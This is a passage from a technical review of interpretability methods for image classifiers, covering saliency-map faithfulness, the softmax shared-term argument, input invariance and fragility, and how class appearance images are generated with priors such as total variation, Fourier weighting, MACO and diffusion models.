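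Shah and colleagues demonstrated leakage only on artificial data, so it is uncertain how far this carries over to photographs. An object in a photograph can be almost anywhere, not just in one of two blocks, so leakage could spread over much of the picture. That would fit both the scattered dots on the background of raw maps and the poor DiffROAR scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. Shah and colleagues also left open how adversarial training suppresses leakage in larger networks.

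### Covering the object is a different test

Many researchers judge a map by localisation, which is how well it matches an outline a person has drawn around the object. Localisation is a good stand-in for faithfulness only if the network relies on the object. Researchers could confirm that it did in BlockMNIST, but they usually can't with ordinary photographs, where a map may match the outline even though the classifier relies on the background.

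In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks produce maps that match such outlines better. They compared 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million parameters, including two vision transformers, on pictures of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. If the outline contained 10,000 pixels, they took the map's 10,000 top-ranked pixels and calculated the share that lay inside the outline. A random ranking would score about the share of the image that the outline covers. The ranges in the table run from the lowest-scoring network to the highest.

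| Dataset | Outline's share of the image | Saliency map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 32–37% | 31–46% |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 18.1% | 25–30% | 20–35% |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 1.4% | 1.4–3.3% | 0.9–2.4% |

Network size made little difference to localisation. In 90 comparisons within families of networks, covering five explanation methods and two measures of localisation, the largest network was significantly better than the others in only 11. A smaller network did as well or better in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the significant differences were small. Pretraining on a large dataset made the maps depend more on the network's weights, but it didn't consistently improve localisation.

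The saliency maps' scores on pets are surprisingly low, even though all but one of the networks separated the classes almost perfectly. But a faithful map might score only slightly higher, because this measure, like the contest's bounding boxes, gives a lower score when a network uses only part of an object. For example, if the animal's outline covers 30% of the image and the network relies on the face, which fills a fifth of that outline, a map that ranks the face first and all other pixels at random scores about 40%.

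The collapsed-lung results are even harder to interpret. The networks detected the condition reasonably well, yet their saliency maps were close to chance. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the marked area, such as imaging artefacts. That is possible, but BlockMNIST shows that an ordinary network can use the right evidence and still have large gradients elsewhere. Researchers could investigate by covering the marked area, preferably with a fill that doesn't itself trigger a detection, and checking whether the networks still detect the condition.

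## Can the saliency map change while the classification stays the same?

A classifier's decisions depend only on how the class scores compare with one another, but a saliency map is computed from the gradient of just one score. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every photograph and still have different saliency maps. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed this out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* and concluded that the gradients of individual scores are "meaningless on their own".

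### A term shared by every class

Take an image with two pixels and a classifier with two classes:

S₁ = 3·x₁ and S₂ = x₁

The gradient of the first score is (3, 0), so the saliency map marks only the first pixel. Adding 10·x₂ to both scores keeps the difference between them at 2·x₁, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. For x₁ = 0.5 they are 73% and 27%, whatever the value of x₂. But the gradient of the first score is now (3, 10), so the second pixel ranks highest in the map even though it never affects the classification.

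The same thing happens with any function g of the image, as long as every class gets the same g:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(g)·exp(S_c) / (exp(g)·Σ_k exp(S_k)) = P_c

Adding the same function g(I) of the image to every class score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it adds ∂g/∂I to the gradient of every score. With a suitable g, the saliency map could look like anything.

Ordinary training does little to constrain g, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023) show in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* that the derivative of the loss with respect to a shared term is zero, so further training would not remove it. They also added such a term to a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. The probabilities and the Grad-CAM maps computed from them did not change, but the maps computed from the scores no longer marked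 the soccer ball or the dog in the test photographs.

Deletion tests have the same problem if they record the score. In the two-pixel example, changing x₂ from 1 to 0 lowers the first class's score by 10 but leaves its probability unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend recording the probability or the accuracy instead.

This proves that the map isn't unique, but not that the maps of ordinary networks are misleading, since nobody has deliberately added a g to those networks. Whether their maps are misleading depends on how much of each score's gradient the rival classes share.

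### The gradient of the log-probability

One way to remove the shared term is to differentiate the logarithm of the probability:

log P_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k)

∂ log P_c/∂I = ∂S_c/∂I − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂I

Adding g to every score adds ∂g/∂I to the first part and Σ_k P_k ∂g/∂I to the second. The probabilities sum to one, so the second addition also equals ∂g/∂I and the two cancel. In the example, the result at x₁ = 0.5 is (0.54, 0) with or without the extra 10·x₂.

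Like the probability's gradient in the first section, this one approaches zero as the network becomes certain. Rearranging the formula shows how quickly:

∂ log P_c/∂I = (1 − P_c) × (∂S_c/∂I − Σ_{k≠c} α_k ∂S_k/∂I), where α_k = P_k / (1 − P_c)

The bracket compares the class with a weighted average of its rivals, in which the most likely rivals get the most weight. The factor in front falls from 0.5 at a probability of 50% to 0.001 at 99.9%. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise, for instance from the randomness of training, can then obscure the gradient. This seems overstated for noise in the network's weights, which affects the probability only through the scores and should shrink by the same factor. Rounding error is a more likely problem. The factor is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't change their ranking, and a program can display the bracket alone.

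Wang and Wang proposed using the bracket as an explanation in 2022. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025). On nine ImageNet networks, they changed pixel values by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that followed the score's gradient mainly raised the score, while changes that followed the bracket raised the probability and the accuracy. This is expected from the definitions, but the gap in real networks suggests that a good part of a score's gradient has little to do with choosing between classes.

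Their results on bird photographs are consistent with this. They used images in which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%, and computed Grad-CAM maps without the final ReLU. The maps for the two leading species looked much alike when computed from the scores, but were almost complementary when computed from the probabilities. The researchers then blurred everything except the regions marked as positive for the second species. That species' share of the pair's combined probability rose from 29% to 46% with the map from the score, and to 76% with the map from the probability. Bird species resemble each other closely, so the shared part may well be smaller for a goose and a lemon.

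Researchers still disagree about whether to differentiate class scores or probabilities. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that most activation-map methods use scores, and proves that Grad-CAM's map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between its maps for scores. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods localised better with scores, though their overall results varied between the two. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods such as Grad-CAM whose gradients can vanish. In their preliminary tests, log-probabilities mostly gave the same maps as probabilities.

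### Scores as densities

If a score's gradient could look like anything, it is odd that real ones tend to resemble the photograph at all. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that a classifier also contains a rough model of what images of each class look like. Suppose we define the probability density of an image I together with a class c as

p(I, c) = exp(S_c(I)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal to one. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives the probability of c for a known image, and the result is exactly the softmax. If all classes are equally common, it also follows that

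log p(I | c) = S_c(I) + constant

so the score is an unnormalised log-density, meaning a log-density with an unknown constant left out. Its gradient describes how to make the picture more typical of its class. In the two-pixel example, adding 10·x₂ to both scores makes an image with x₂ = 1 about 22,000 times as dense as the same image with x₂ = 0, in both classes. The model of the images has changed completely, and the classification has not changed at all.

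On this reading, a saliency map for "goose" might mark the water because goose photographs usually contain water, even if swan and duck photographs contain just as much. The map would then show something about goose photographs but little about how the network distinguishes geese from swans.

The algebra holds for any softmax classifier, but it doesn't make the density a good one. Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that the density happens to be close to that of real images, and that the closer it is, the more sensible the gradients look. To test this, they needed a way to improve or worsen the density, and they used score matching. (In that name, "score" means the gradient of a log-density, not a class score.) The method tries to make the model's log-density gradient equal to that of the real data. The real gradient is unknown, but a known identity turns the mean squared difference between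 the two into

J = average of [Σ_i ∂²S_c/∂x_i² + ½ Σ_i (∂S_c/∂x_i)²] + constant

where the average runs over real images. Lowering J makes the score flat at each real image and makes it curve downwards in the surrounding directions, so that real images sit near peaks. Second derivatives are expensive to compute. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated their sum from how much the score changes when they add slight noise to the image, which takes one extra forward pass. Without a further penalty, training collapsed by putting an infinitely sharp peak on every training image.

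They trained four versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first used ordinary training and the second used score matching. The third used "anti-score-matching", which pushed the curvature in the opposite direction, up to a limit. The fourth used only a penalty on the size of the gradient. To judge the densities, they generated pictures from each network by following the score's gradient uphill, then measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class.

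| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-size penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

The maps changed as the hypothesis predicts. The score-matched and penalised networks produced maps that followed the objects in the photographs more clearly than the ordinary network's, and the anti-score-matched network produced the noisiest maps. The score-matched and penalised networks also lost the least accuracy when the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value.

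In a further test, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four networks to rank pixels by their importance to the ordinary network. The score-matched and penalised networks' gradients identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. The gradients from those two networks probably reflect something general about the photographs, such as where the object is, rather than anything particular to the network under test.

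The density explanation has two problems. First, the ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so its density matched real photographs poorly, and a good match can't explain why its gradients look sensible. Second, the gradient-size penalty isn't designed to match the data's density, yet it gave more recognisable pictures than score matching in the main comparison. A wider search did find a score-matched network with 75.37% accuracy and 85.64% of its pictures recognised, but a neighbouring setting gave 76.40% and 63.96%, so the share of pictures recognised can vary widely between similar settings. Since J also penalises the gradient's size, smoothness could explain much of the improvement in the maps.

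### Gradients that look like the photograph

Adversarially trained networks show the effect most clearly. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) describes their saliency maps as showing structures from the image, and those of ordinary networks as barely related to it. Researchers call maps that show such structures perceptually aligned gradients.

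*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains these gradients geometrically. Realistic photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel grids, and we can picture them as a thin surface, or manifold, in that space. Some small changes to a photograph lead along the manifold to another plausible photograph, while others, such as adding static, lead off it. Suppose the second of two pixels never varies in real pictures, and an output has the gradient (3, 1). If we add independent noise of equal variance to both pixels, the mean squared change in the output is proportional to 9 + 1. The noise in the second pixel is off-manifold and causes a tenth of this change. The off-manifold part of the gradient also makes up a tenth of its squared length. The paper proves that these two shares are always equal for very small noise. If off-manifold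 noise does not affect a network's output, the gradient must therefore point along the manifold.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction. The proposed reason the off-manifold part shrinks first is that separating the classes requires some sensitivity along the surface but none off it. In the example, reducing the 3 lowers accuracy but reducing the 1 does not.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training at many strengths. To estimate the surface, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise along the surface. Stronger training reduced sensitivity to off-manifold noise and at first left sensitivity to noise along the surface roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, both sensitivities fell, and accuracy fell steeply.

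Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients with the log-density gradient estimated by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. As robustness increased, the similarity also rose, peaked at moderate robustness and then declined. This is better evidence than inspecting the maps by eye, because the comparison gradient came from an independent model.

Under Srinivas and colleagues' theory, unlike the density explanation, the best possible classifier has gradients only on the parts of an image that carry information about the class, not on everything typical of the class. They added a distracting letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. The ordinary network already reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the robust network reacted much less still. But a diffusion model's gradient covers the whole picture, including the background, so similarity to it can't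 show that a classifier's gradient is limited to the informative parts. Srinivas and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces the effect.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got image-like gradients on ImageNet with only a penalty on the gradient's size. Their vision transformer classified 51.58% of images correctly under attack, against 56.12% with adversarial training and 0% with ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 77.78%, down from 84.19%. They studied the gradient of the loss, which is the log-probability's gradient with the sign reversed. Adding the same g to every class score doesn't change this gradient, yet the ordinary networks' gradients still looked like noise, so the freedom to add a g can't be the main cause of speckle.

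The robust gradients fell mostly on the edges in the photograph, so the earlier caution about maps that resemble an edge detector's output applies to them too.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the density directly by training one architecture with a mixing weight that ran from 0 (classification only) to 1 (modelling the images only). They compared the networks' maps with regions that people had clicked as useful for recognising the object. The match was best at 0.3. At 0 the maps were fragmented, and above 0.3 they gradually lost their focus. So some density training helps, but the simple hypothesis that a better density always means a better map looks wrong. The comparison also measures only agreement with people, which isn't the same as faithfulness to the network.

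The softmax argument has had some influence on image generation, where a classifier's gradient can steer a generator towards a class. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites the argument as a reason to use an adversarially trained classifier, on the grounds that the attack used in training depends on the classifier's gradients. This reasoning holds for the gradient of the loss, but adversarial training puts no new constraint on the gradient of a single class score, because a term added to every class score cancels in the loss that the attack uses.

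### Shifting the pixel values

A program can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, asked which saliency maps depend on this choice. They trained a network on handwritten digits coded from 0 to 1, then made a copy for digits coded from −1 to 0. If a first-layer unit computes w · x + b and m is added to every image, changing the bias to b − w · m cancels the shift, so all later values stay the same. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%.

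Plain gradients were the same in both networks, and so were guided backpropagation pictures. Gradient times input changed because the pixel values changed while the gradient did not. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, also changed when the baseline was all zeros. In the two-pixel network from the first section, S = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), subtracting 1 from each pixel turns the image (0.5, 0.2) into (−0.5, −0.8), and adding a bias of 1 inside the ReLU keeps the score at 2.4.

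| Method | Coded from 0 to 1 | Coded from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (6, −3) | (6, −3) |
| Gradient × input | (3, −0.6) | (−3, 2.4) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline all zeros | (3, −0.6) | (−3, 2.4) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (3, −0.6) | (3, −0.6) |

Both signs flip in the middle rows because zero means black in one coding and white in the other. Kindermans and colleagues call this a failure of "input invariance" and treat it as a sign of unreliability. The criticism is fair for gradient times input, which implicitly compares the image with zero. With integrated gradients, one map compares the image with black and the other with white, and the user is responsible for choosing a baseline that means the same thing in both codings. When the researchers shifted the images by a checkered pattern instead of a constant, even the black baseline gave different maps, but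 a baseline shifted by the same pattern would have given the same map.

None of this counts against the class saliency map, which uses the plain gradient. SmoothGrad is equally safe when it averages plain gradients.

### Small changes to the image or the model

A change too slight to see can drastically alter a photograph's saliency map without changing the predicted label. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) found this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. Altering the model can also make its maps misleading without noticeably harming its accuracy, according to *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019).

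For ReLU networks, Sarpong and Commey attribute the effect of small image changes on the saliency map to the jumps in the gradient described earlier. A small image change that crosses such a jump can change the map a lot while barely changing the prediction. The gradient is correct on both sides of the jump, so in that sense the method hasn't failed.

Even so, this fragility is a more serious problem for the map than the softmax argument. Using the log-probability instead of the class score removes a shared term, but its gradient can also change abruptly. A doctor looking at the map of an X-ray wants to know what the network relies on in X-rays like this one. If an X-ray that looks the same and gets the same diagnosis has a different map, neither map shows this. Deliberate manipulation matters mainly where someone has a motive for it, but because it is possible, a plausible map is not enough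 reason to trust a model from an untrusted source.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists unstable and manipulated maps among the signs of wider statistical fragility in interpretability research. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can meet certain intuitive requirements for broad classes of models.

Training can make maps more stable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reviews work that links the maps' fragility to how sharply the score curves around an image, and lists remedies such as smoother activation functions, penalties on curvature and adversarial training. Because new activation functions can lower accuracy and explicit penalties are hard to scale, it proposes getting the same effect from the training procedure. All of these remedies produce a different classifier, so they are more useful for training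 a new network than for explaining a decision an existing one has already made.

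## How is a class appearance image made, and what do image priors add to it?

A slight change to a photograph can alter its saliency map drastically. A class appearance image isn't tied to any photograph, so it could in principle give a steadier picture of the features the network uses to recognise a goose. But the choice of starting image for the search, and of the rule that keeps the result from turning into coloured static, can affect the picture as much as the network does.

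### The objective and the algorithm

Simonyan and colleagues searched for an image with a high class score and a small norm:

maximise S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily large values count against the image. Without this penalty the search might never settle, because a class score has no upper limit and may keep rising as the contrast grows. In its simplest form, the search is gradient ascent:

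1. Start from the zero image, in which every pixel value is 0.
2. Run the network forwards on the current image, then backwards to get the input gradient ∂S_c/∂I.
3. Subtract 2λI, the gradient of the penalty.
4. Move the image a small step η in the resulting direction: I ← I + η(∂S_c/∂I − 2λI).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the objective stops rising, then add the mean of the training images.

The last step is needed because the network's training images were centred on zero. The zero image therefore corresponds to the average photograph, which is little more than a blur and gives the search almost no information about the class. Simonyan and colleagues published no values for λ, the step size or the number of steps, so nobody can reproduce their pictures exactly.

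*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* also reports maximising the class probability, P_c, but the results were "not visually prominent". P_c can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Its small gradient may have added to the problem. The gradient contains P_c as a factor, which is only 0.001 when a network has no preference among 1,000 classes, so the first steps are tiny.

### From a linear classifier to a deep network

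For a linear classifier with S = w · I, the answer takes one line of algebra. The gradient of the objective is w − 2λI, which is zero at

I = w/(2λ)

With w = (4, −2) and λ = 0.5, the best image is (4, −2). Its score is 4 × 4 + (−2) × (−2) = 20, the penalty is 0.5 × 20 = 10, and the objective is 20 − 10 = 10. With a step size of 0.5, the search moves from (0, 0) to (2, −1), then (3, −1.5), then (3.5, −1.75), halving the remaining distance at each step. Halving λ would double the best image to (8, −4) without changing its pattern.

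This classifier's saliency map is (4, 2) for every photograph. Both methods therefore show the same weights, except that the map drops their signs.

In a deep network, the gradient of the class score, ∂S_c/∂I, depends on the image. The first step from the zero image follows the gradient there, which is in effect a signed saliency map of the average photograph. Each later step uses the gradient at the image the previous step produced. If the search converges, ∂S_c/∂I equals 2λI, so the final image is proportional to its own gradient. A real photograph of a goose has a different gradient, so its saliency map can look quite unlike the class appearance image.

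A class appearance image can leave out evidence against the class entirely, even when a saliency map from the same network marks that evidence most strongly. The four-pixel network from the earlier sections, S = 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 3·max(0, x₃ − x₄), shows this. At the image (0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5), its gradient is (2, 2, −3, 3), so the saliency map marks x₃ and x₄ most strongly. Gradient ascent from the other example image, (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5), with λ = 0.5 ends at (2, 2, 0, 0), if we ignore the upper limit of 1 on pixel values. The last two pixels can only lower the score, and setting them to zero is enough to prevent that.

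The result also depends on the starting point. The picture (2, 2, 0, 0) has a score of 6 and an objective of 2, but a search that starts at the zero image stays there, at a local maximum with an objective of 0. Both ReLUs output zero at that image, and programs normally take the gradient there to be zero. A large network has so many units that some are always on, but its objective also has many local maxima.

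### Confident labels for unrecognisable pictures

An image can score very high for a class and still be unrecognisable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, repeated the 2013 procedure with some changes on a public copy of the network that won the 2012 contest. They followed the gradient of the class probability, started from the training mean plus faint noise, and stopped when the network assigned the class a probability of 99.99%. The resulting pictures were mostly unrecognisable.

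They also searched without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that makes random changes to images and keeps those that raise the class probability. One version changed pixels independently and produced static. The other evolved formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which gives symmetrical and repeating patterns. After fewer than 50 rounds, a network trained on handwritten digits classified static as a digit with 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet network was harder to fool.

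| Images shown to the ImageNet network | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| Validation photographs, all | 60.3% |
| Validation photographs, correctly classified | 86.7% |
| Evolved static, after 20,000 rounds | 21.59% |
| Evolved patterns, after 5,000 rounds | 88.11% |

Even among the static images, 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99% confidence. The network's confidence was about as high for the evolved patterns as for the photographs it classified correctly, so high confidence alone can't show that a picture resembles its class.

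Some of the patterns carry over to other networks, though many are specific to one. A second network of the same design, trained from different random weights, gave about 64% of the patterns the same label. Between two different designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the share was only 17–21%.

Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks with the fooling images as an extra class. On ImageNet, this lowered the network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because it had learned to recognise their general style. On the digits, 15 rounds of retraining didn't help.

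One proposed explanation is that the region of images a classifier labels "goose" can be far larger than the region that contains geese, so the search can go deep into the part without geese. If the class score is interpreted as a density, the search climbs to a peak of the network's implicit density, which for an ordinary classifier matches real photographs poorly.

An image prior (or regulariser) is a penalty or constraint that keeps the search near natural-looking images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the connection to probability explicit in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Maximising S − λR, for any penalty R, finds the peak of a density proportional to exp(S − λR), so the penalty acts as if natural images had the density exp(−λR).

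For the 2013 penalty, R = ‖I‖², every pixel varies independently of its neighbours under that density, so images drawn from it look like static. The penalty limits contrast but does not favour smooth images. For example, the pixel rows (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both have a squared norm of 4, so the penalty is the same for both, although the first has a single edge and the second changes sign at every pixel.

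### Penalising and blurring fine detail

Optimizing an image without a prior tends to produce fine noise. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to large high-frequency components in the gradient, which change rapidly from pixel to pixel, whereas natural images consist mainly of slow changes. The network's depth may also contribute. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which studies an image generator rather than a classifier, obtained clear images from early convolutional layers without a prior. It attributes their clarity to the gradient passing through few convolutional blocks on its way back to the image.

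Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. For the two rows above, the absolute differences add up to 2 for the edge and 6 for the flicker, so the edge does get a lower penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi used total variation in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) to reconstruct photographs from a network's hidden outputs. The penalty removes speckle, but it also favours flat patches of colour, which can make fur or grass look painted.

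They raised each difference to a power β, which determines how the penalty for a sharp edge compares with the penalty for a gradual change. A brightness change of 1 between two adjacent pixels adds 1 to the penalty. The same change spread over four equal steps adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 for β = 1, but only 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for β = 2. They chose β above 1 to remove isolated spikes and accepted softer edges as a result.

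Other methods change the image directly between steps. In supplementary experiments, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the image by 1 − γ after each step, which is equivalent to the 2013 penalty with γ = 2ηλ. With γ = 0.01, the pictures became more recognisable and the average confidence fell to 98.6%. They then added a slight blur at every step and set the faintest 20% of pixels to zero, which made the pictures sparser. With smaller gradient steps and a stronger blur, some pictures became even clearer, but many classes no longer reached 99% confidence.

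Yosinski and colleagues developed blurring and clipping further in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the paper's pictures for units in the fifth convolutional layer as a mixture of animals, flowers and more abstract objects. It also stresses that the choice of regulariser changes the results significantly.

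Blurring suppresses genuine edges as well as noise, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. One remedy is a bilateral filter, which smooths within regions but not across strong edges. Another is to blur the gradient instead of the image. Fine detail can then still build up if it appears in the gradient consistently across steps.

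### Random shifts and Fourier waves

A picture that depends on exact pixel positions should lose its score when it moves slightly. A fine checkerboard, for instance, turns into its own negative after a shift of one pixel. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka's "Inceptionism" post of 2015 used this idea, and later methods have extended it to rotation, scaling, cropping and added noise. The search then maximises an average:

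maximise the average of S_c(τ(I)) over random transformations τ

Transforming the image during the search removes patterns that work in only one alignment. It may also encourage repetition. If the transformations include small crops, each crop has to score highly by itself, and it can do so if a beak or a patch of feathers is repeated throughout the image.

Another approach changes the coordinates of the search from pixels to waves. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradual ones to fine ripples. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) searched over these waves, with larger weights on the broad ones.

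If a wave contributes v·z to the image, where v is a fixed weight and z is the number the search adjusts, the gradient for z is multiplied by v, and each change in z is multiplied by v again when it is applied to the image. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave with ten times the weight therefore changes 100 times as fast. The search can still reach every image, but it fills in broad shapes first and tends to end at a smoother local maximum.

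The weights are essential because a Fourier transform alone only rotates the coordinates, which leaves plain gradient ascent unchanged. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form with suppressing noise, but their printed algorithm has no weights, so the smoothness of their pictures probably comes more from its random shifts, rotations and scalings.

For this approach, Olah and colleagues needed about a dozen kinds of transformation on VGG. Fel and colleagues found that the approach breaks down on newer networks. When they used a vision transformer to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the pictures had far more fine ripples than real photographs. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

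Their alternative, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over the ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so the constraint should leave room for recognisable shapes. It also fixes the picture's norm, since the squared magnitudes sum to the squared norm, up to a constant factor, so no λ is needed.

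A drawback of the constraint is that MACO must use the same mix of broad and fine waves for every class, though it can arrange them differently. Its pictures of a honeycomb and a plain sky therefore have the same mix, although real photographs of them do not.

Fel and colleagues used FlexiViT, a vision transformer, to test what each part of the method contributes. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the features a separate network computes for the pictures with those it computes for real photographs, and lower values mean closer agreement. Each indented row removes one more part than the row above it.

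| Version | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| – no transparency mask | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| – no random crops either | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| – no added noise either | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method of 2017 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| – no transformations | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Within each method, the less natural images have higher scores, so the transformations make images more natural but lower their scores. MACO still does better than the Fourier method on both measures, which suggests that some priors can make images more natural with a smaller loss in score.

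The transparency mask in the table hides parts of the picture that had little influence on the score. MACO computes the mask by averaging the input gradients from all the steps of the search, much as SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of an image. Masking barely changes the class score.

Six other classifiers also recognised more of the MACO pictures made from a ResNet (82–97%) than of the Fourier pictures (20–64%). In a study with 174 people, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and judged which would excite a given class unit more. Those who had seen MACO pictures of the unit did better than those who had seen Fourier pictures. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from people who had seen no pictures of the unit.

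### Different starting points

A single picture can't adequately represent a class with several distinct appearances. The class "grocery store" includes both shopfronts and rows of vegetables, and one search may blend the two into a scene that no photograph shows. Simonyan and colleagues had already noticed that their pictures combined different aspects of a class.

Nguyen and colleagues got visibly different pictures of the same class by starting the search from different draws of faint random noise. But the search often arrives at similar pictures, and any differences may not match the real varieties of the class. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), the same three researchers grouped the training photographs of a class by how the network represents them, and started one search from the average of each group. This separates the different looks of a class, but the average also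 supplies colours and a rough layout that the network might not have produced by itself.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) goes further and starts from a single photograph I₀. It then maximises

S_c(τ(I)) − λ‖f_ℓ(τ(I)) − f_ℓ(τ(I₀))‖

where f_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ, and both images undergo the same random transformation τ. The choice of layer determines what the search may change. Penalising differences in pixel values leads to faint patterns across the whole image, as in an attack meant to fool the network. Penalising differences in a late layer lets strange new objects appear. An early layer works best, because the search then mostly exaggerates details that are already there.

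The paper used this to examine mistakes. In one photograph of a barber's shop that the network had labelled as a truck, the search turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. But the method can also add things the network never detected. Starting from an iguana, it will produce parts of a school bus when set to raise the "school bus" score, even though that class is among those the iguana suppresses most. The paper therefore masks the result with an attribution map, scaled against many other photographs, so that only regions that already excite the unit remain visible.

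People asked to predict a hidden unit's response to new photographs chose correctly 58.4% of the time with accentuated pictures, 55.9% with the photographs that activate the unit most, and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but the standard errors are about five percentage points, so these averages are weak evidence that accentuation helps more than real photographs.

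### Learned generators and diffusion models

The priors so far describe natural images with a formula or a few statistics. A neural network can learn a much richer description. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) contrasts Mahendran and Vedaldi's hand-designed prior with a network that learns one implicitly as it is trained to reconstruct photographs from their features. Once trained, the network reconstructs each image in a single forward pass, which takes about 5 milliseconds.

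*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) applied a learned prior to activation maximisation. A generator network G turns a short list of numbers h, called a code, into an image. The search keeps both networks fixed and changes only the code:

maximise S_c(G(h)) − λ‖h‖²

The gradient passes back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the code. The search can reach only images that the generator can produce, which practically rules out static and makes the results look much more like photographs. The generator also adds things that usually accompany an object, such as shadows and backgrounds, whether or not the classifier responds to them.

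More recent methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Diffexplainer* (2024) searches for the numerical form of a text prompt that makes such a model produce images with a high output for the chosen class. *DEXTER* (2025) does something similar with Stable Diffusion, but maximises the logarithm of the class probability. This avoids tiny steps at the start of the search, but the logarithm can still rise because the scores of rival classes fall.

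Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can steer the generator only towards things that text can describe, and many hidden features in a network have no name. They also object to searching for a maximum at all, because the peak of a density can be very unlike its typical samples. In static centred on mid-grey, the most probable single image is uniformly grey, yet a random sample practically never looks like that. They therefore draw samples from

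q(I) ∝ p(I) · exp(β·s(I))

where p(I) is the diffusion model's density for natural images, s(I) is the activation of the chosen unit, and β sets the strength of the pull towards high activations. Suppose the model produces two kinds of image, one 90% of the time with an activation of 0 and the other 10% of the time with an activation of 2. With β = 1 the second kind rises to 45% of the samples, and with β = 2 to 86%. Among all densities with the same average activation, q is the one closest to p (in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one density departs from another).

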